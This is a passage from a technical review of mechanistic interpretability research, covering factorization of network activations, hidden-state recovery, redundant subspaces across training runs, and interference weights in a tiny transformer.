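The last row shows that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Hiding the buzzsaws from the original network raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, and the edit raised it by 12.4, or about 39% as much. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the edit, but could not raise that share beyond about 50% without harming the network's other abilities.

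These results are good evidence that NMF can find directions the network uses. They are weaker evidence for preferring factors to single units, because each direction was almost a single channel and the edit was close to switching that channel off. The experiment also involved only one layer. The other layers were much harder to interpret, so there were no later factors to connect to, and the only edges ran from the factors to the value.

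Factors were also more interpretable in networks trained on more data. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged how many of each network's eight factors were interpretable. The average share judged interpretable rose from 20% with 100 levels to 84% with 100,000, while the share of unseen levels that the networks completed rose from 63% to 99%. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on. Still, a factorization that fails on a small network trained on little data may fail because the network has memorized its examples.

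### Five hidden processes in separate subspaces

Shai and colleagues generated their training data from five processes running in parallel, so they could compare a network's activations with known hidden variables. Their main transformer has four layers and a residual stream of 120 numbers. Tracking each process separately should take 10 dimensions, far fewer than a combined representation would take. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from about 100 before training to 11 afterward.

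To find the subspace for one process, the researchers varied its symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed, then applied PCA to the activations. If the five subspaces were exactly at right angles, their separate dimensions would add up to the dimension of all five together. They added up to 14, and the combined dimension was 12, so the subspaces were close to right angles but overlapped somewhat.

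The separation starts in the token embeddings, before any attention or MLP. Three processes have three symbols each and two have four. Representing their symbols separately takes 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions, and the trained embeddings used about 12.

The network also learned separate representations when each process depended on the symbols from the processes before it. In that experiment, an observer who knew the symbols could still update their belief about each process separately without losing information.

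Shai and colleagues then broke this condition by randomly replacing some of the tokens. If one process's symbol looks implausible, the whole token may be noise, so an ideal observer should also trust the other four symbols less. This links the beliefs about the five processes, and tracking them separately makes predictions worse. With 20% of tokens randomized, the network's activations still ended up close to the number of dimensions needed for separate tracking. With more noise, the network first compressed its activations to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, then expanded them later. The right number of factors could therefore change during training, even though the data stay the same.

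Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers tend to represent hidden variables separately, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate. Recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence one step at a time, showed the pattern less consistently. The main experiments measure the geometry of the activations and do not test how removing a subspace affects the predictions.

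The results support the idea that a few directions can describe a layer, but they don't imply that semi-NMF would find the right ones. Suppose a network tracks two three-state processes in separate two-dimensional subspaces. Semi-NMF could use six factors, one for each state, with the states' probabilities as coefficients. But the activations are bounded and span only four dimensions, so they fit inside a shape with five corners. Every activation is then a non-negative combination of those corners. Five factors can therefore fit the data exactly, and most such sets would mix the two processes.

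A perfect fit would therefore not show that the factors match the hidden variables. Researchers would need to check whether some group of factors spans each process's subspace. Because each hidden variable needs at least two dimensions, the connection between two of them would be a matrix of edges.

### Comparing recovered states with known ones

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested a simpler set of units against a known answer. The networks were transformers with two layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and four heads per layer. They learned to predict sequences of 40 symbols generated by a hidden process with four states and six possible symbols.

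X used k-means to sort the activations after the second layer into four clusters. K-means is like semi-NMF with each input belonging to a single group. He used labelled sequences to match the clusters to the hidden states. On new sequences, he measured how often the activations moved from one cluster to another between tokens. He compared these rates with the true probabilities of moving between states using KL divergence, where a lower number means a better match.

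The experiment had three levels of difficulty. In the easy version, each state usually produces its own symbols, while in the hard version all four states produce similar ones. X ran each version with five random starts:

| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

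In the easy version, the clusters match the hidden process far better than shuffled labels do, but an untrained network with random weights does almost as well. The match is therefore not evidence that the trained network learned the states. The current symbols reveal so much about the state that even random weights can preserve the information. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where it helped in all five runs. X added the untrained networks in a revision, after fixing the main experiment.

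To test whether the clusters affect predictions, X replaced the activation at one position with the average of a chosen cluster. He then measured the divergence between the network's output and the symbols that the corresponding state would produce. In the easy version, the divergence fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right cluster and rose to 0.938 with the wrong one. In the hard version, it fell from 0.039 to about 0.022 with the right cluster and 0.023 with the wrong one, so the choice of cluster made almost no difference.

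X also swapped activations between sequences, which avoids artificial averages. Swaps between clusters changed the output more than swaps within a cluster, by 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard version.

The data in the hard version still come from a process with four states, but a known hidden state need not correspond to a distinct pattern in the network. The network may instead track smoothly changing probabilities, as the transformers in the previous experiment did. Semi-NMF might describe these better than k-means because its coefficients can vary continuously, but X did not try it. In the easy version, his small SAE gave slightly worse results than clustering the activations directly. In the other two versions, its results were clearly worse.

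For factor tracing, the most useful part of this study is the untrained control. Factors from a random network could also recur across inputs and restarts because the inputs have structure, so a study of trained factors should run the same factorization on an untrained copy. The study is less informative about edges, because its transitions run from one token to the next within a layer, not between layers.

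### The same computation in different directions

Networks can also solve a task the same way while using different directions. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers from different random starts. Each had 64 hidden dimensions and learned to predict a four-state Markov chain, a sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before.

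Schiffman looked for directions that both vary across inputs and affect the output. Let A hold the activations with their mean subtracted, and let each column of G be the gradient of one output with respect to the activations on one input. He applied the SVD to AᵀG and used the leading components to select a small subspace. In each network, keeping only three dimensions preserved the original accuracy, and removing those three reduced accuracy to chance.

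The three subspaces were nearly perpendicular, at angles of 75° to 90° to one another. But after Schiffman aligned their coordinates with linear maps, the correlations between the coordinates were close to 0.99. In each subspace, he fitted a linear rule for moving from one token to the next. The rule's eigenvalues, which describe how quickly patterns fade or repeat, closely matched those of the true Markov chain.

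If researchers fitted shared directions to all three networks, they would therefore find little in common. Shared coefficients could work much better, because each network would keep its own directions. However, Schiffman's coordinates can be positive or negative, so his results don't show that the networks would have the same non-negative factors.

A second experiment shows how redundancy can grow during training. Schiffman trained two-layer transformers with 128 hidden dimensions to add numbers modulo 53, using weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. As training continued long after the networks had learned the task, the subspace grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed to do the task stayed about the same, but making the network fail required removing more and more dimensions. A small factor path could likewise remain sufficient for a task while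 becoming less necessary for it.

A path that passes its tests may also be one of several valid circuits in a network, even when researchers can examine that network completely. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work by Méloux and colleagues on networks small enough for them to list every possible explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations.

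### A readable quantity that the output does not use

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat trained transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the answer is

⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 100, B = 7 and D = 2, this gives ⌊100/49⌋ mod 7 = 2. The three networks have ten layers, a residual stream of 384 numbers and 12 heads per layer. They were almost always right, even on combinations of numbers and bases that they had not seen.

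The formula suggests that the network might compute B^D, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Darade and Thorat looked for these quantities using linear regression. From the activations at the token for D, they could predict B^D almost perfectly and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Predicting the quotient directly from N, B and D gave an R² of only 0.50. These results appear to show that the network calculates the quotient at this token and sends it to the output.

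To test whether the output used the quotient, the researchers changed only what the output positions received from the D token through attention. At every layer, they replaced the keys and values those positions read from the D token with ones from another prompt, and left the D token's own activations unchanged. If the output did use the quotient, changing N, B or D in the other prompt should change the answer.

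- When the other prompt had a different N, the network gave its original answer every time.
- When it had a different B, the network also gave its original answer every time.
- When it had a different D, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time.

The output positions therefore used the D token only to determine which digit to report. The quotient was readable at the D token, but this route did not use it. Some of the intermediate quantities were highly readable even before training, so they were present partly because of the architecture and the way the prompts represented the numbers.

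The timing was also evidence against the proposed calculation. The quotient was easiest to read at layer 2, but blocking the output positions' attention to the D token in layers 4 to 9 barely reduced accuracy. Blocking that attention in just the first two layers cut accuracy to 73%.

A semi-NMF fit at the D token could easily include factors that track the quotient, because the method is designed to reproduce whatever varies there. The factors' labels might be correct, and shared coefficients might even link them to similar patterns at the output, but the path would still be wrong. To detect the mistake, researchers would have to intervene on the connection between the two tokens, as Darade and Thorat did.

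They also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. The resulting circuits kept an average of 28.3% of the possible relations between token positions and reached 93.4% accuracy. Information about N, B and D mostly travelled along separate routes and came together at the output positions. The search found 18 distinct relations across the three networks, 17 of which appeared in all three.

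This is much more consistent than the directions in Schiffman's networks, partly because token positions have the same meaning in every run while hidden directions do not. Labelling factors by token position as well as direction could make factor paths easier to compare. The circuits left the MLPs in place, and although Darade and Thorat traced the routes, they did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D.

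### Connections that do no useful work

An edge can also mislead even when the units at both ends make sense. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters trained on English text and code. They represented its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then multiplied the weight matrices together to get a direct weight for every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

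The result has about 331 million connections. All of them pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so thousands of directions have to overlap. Two unrelated units can therefore have a large weight between them. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight if it has no useful effect.

They measured the connections in two ways. A connection's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction loss when they remove it. A negative value means that the connection is harmful. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities:

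½ E[Var_p(a)],

where a lists the amounts that the connection adds to the logits, Var_p is the variance weighted by the model's output probabilities p, and E is the average over the text. If a connection adds w to the logit of a single token with probability p, the estimate for that piece of text is ½w²p(1 − p). A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002. A weight of only 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.02, a hundred times as much.

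In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make the predictions worse, although other parts of the model almost always outweigh it. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth of that of the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking the connections by effectiveness instead of weight moved "E" up to second place.

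Large weights can also cancel each other out. One transcoder feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from token positions. The direct route from position and the route through attention sum to a nearly constant value, so neither explains when the feature is active. Negative weights from spaces are more informative because they help keep the feature inactive on spaces in similar code. Liu and colleagues found similar cancellation between paths in their digit classifier.

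Removing the least effective 70% of all connections increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Removing 85% increased it by 0.07. Removing the connections with the smallest raw weights first increased the loss much more.

The remaining graph still had about 50 million connections (15% of 331 million), 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 48% of the connections had positive average helpfulness, though many of the effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of connections provide 90% of the total benefit, but finding them all by measuring helpfulness would take a lot of computation even in a model this small. They suspect that further progress depends on finding better units rather than a better way to rank the connections.

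The same caution applies to the weight product between two non-negative factors. Factors often share neurons, as the two in the example network share h₂, so even a small set of factors can have overlapping directions. In a trained network, a shared neuron could give a factor an edge to something that is never likely when that factor is active.
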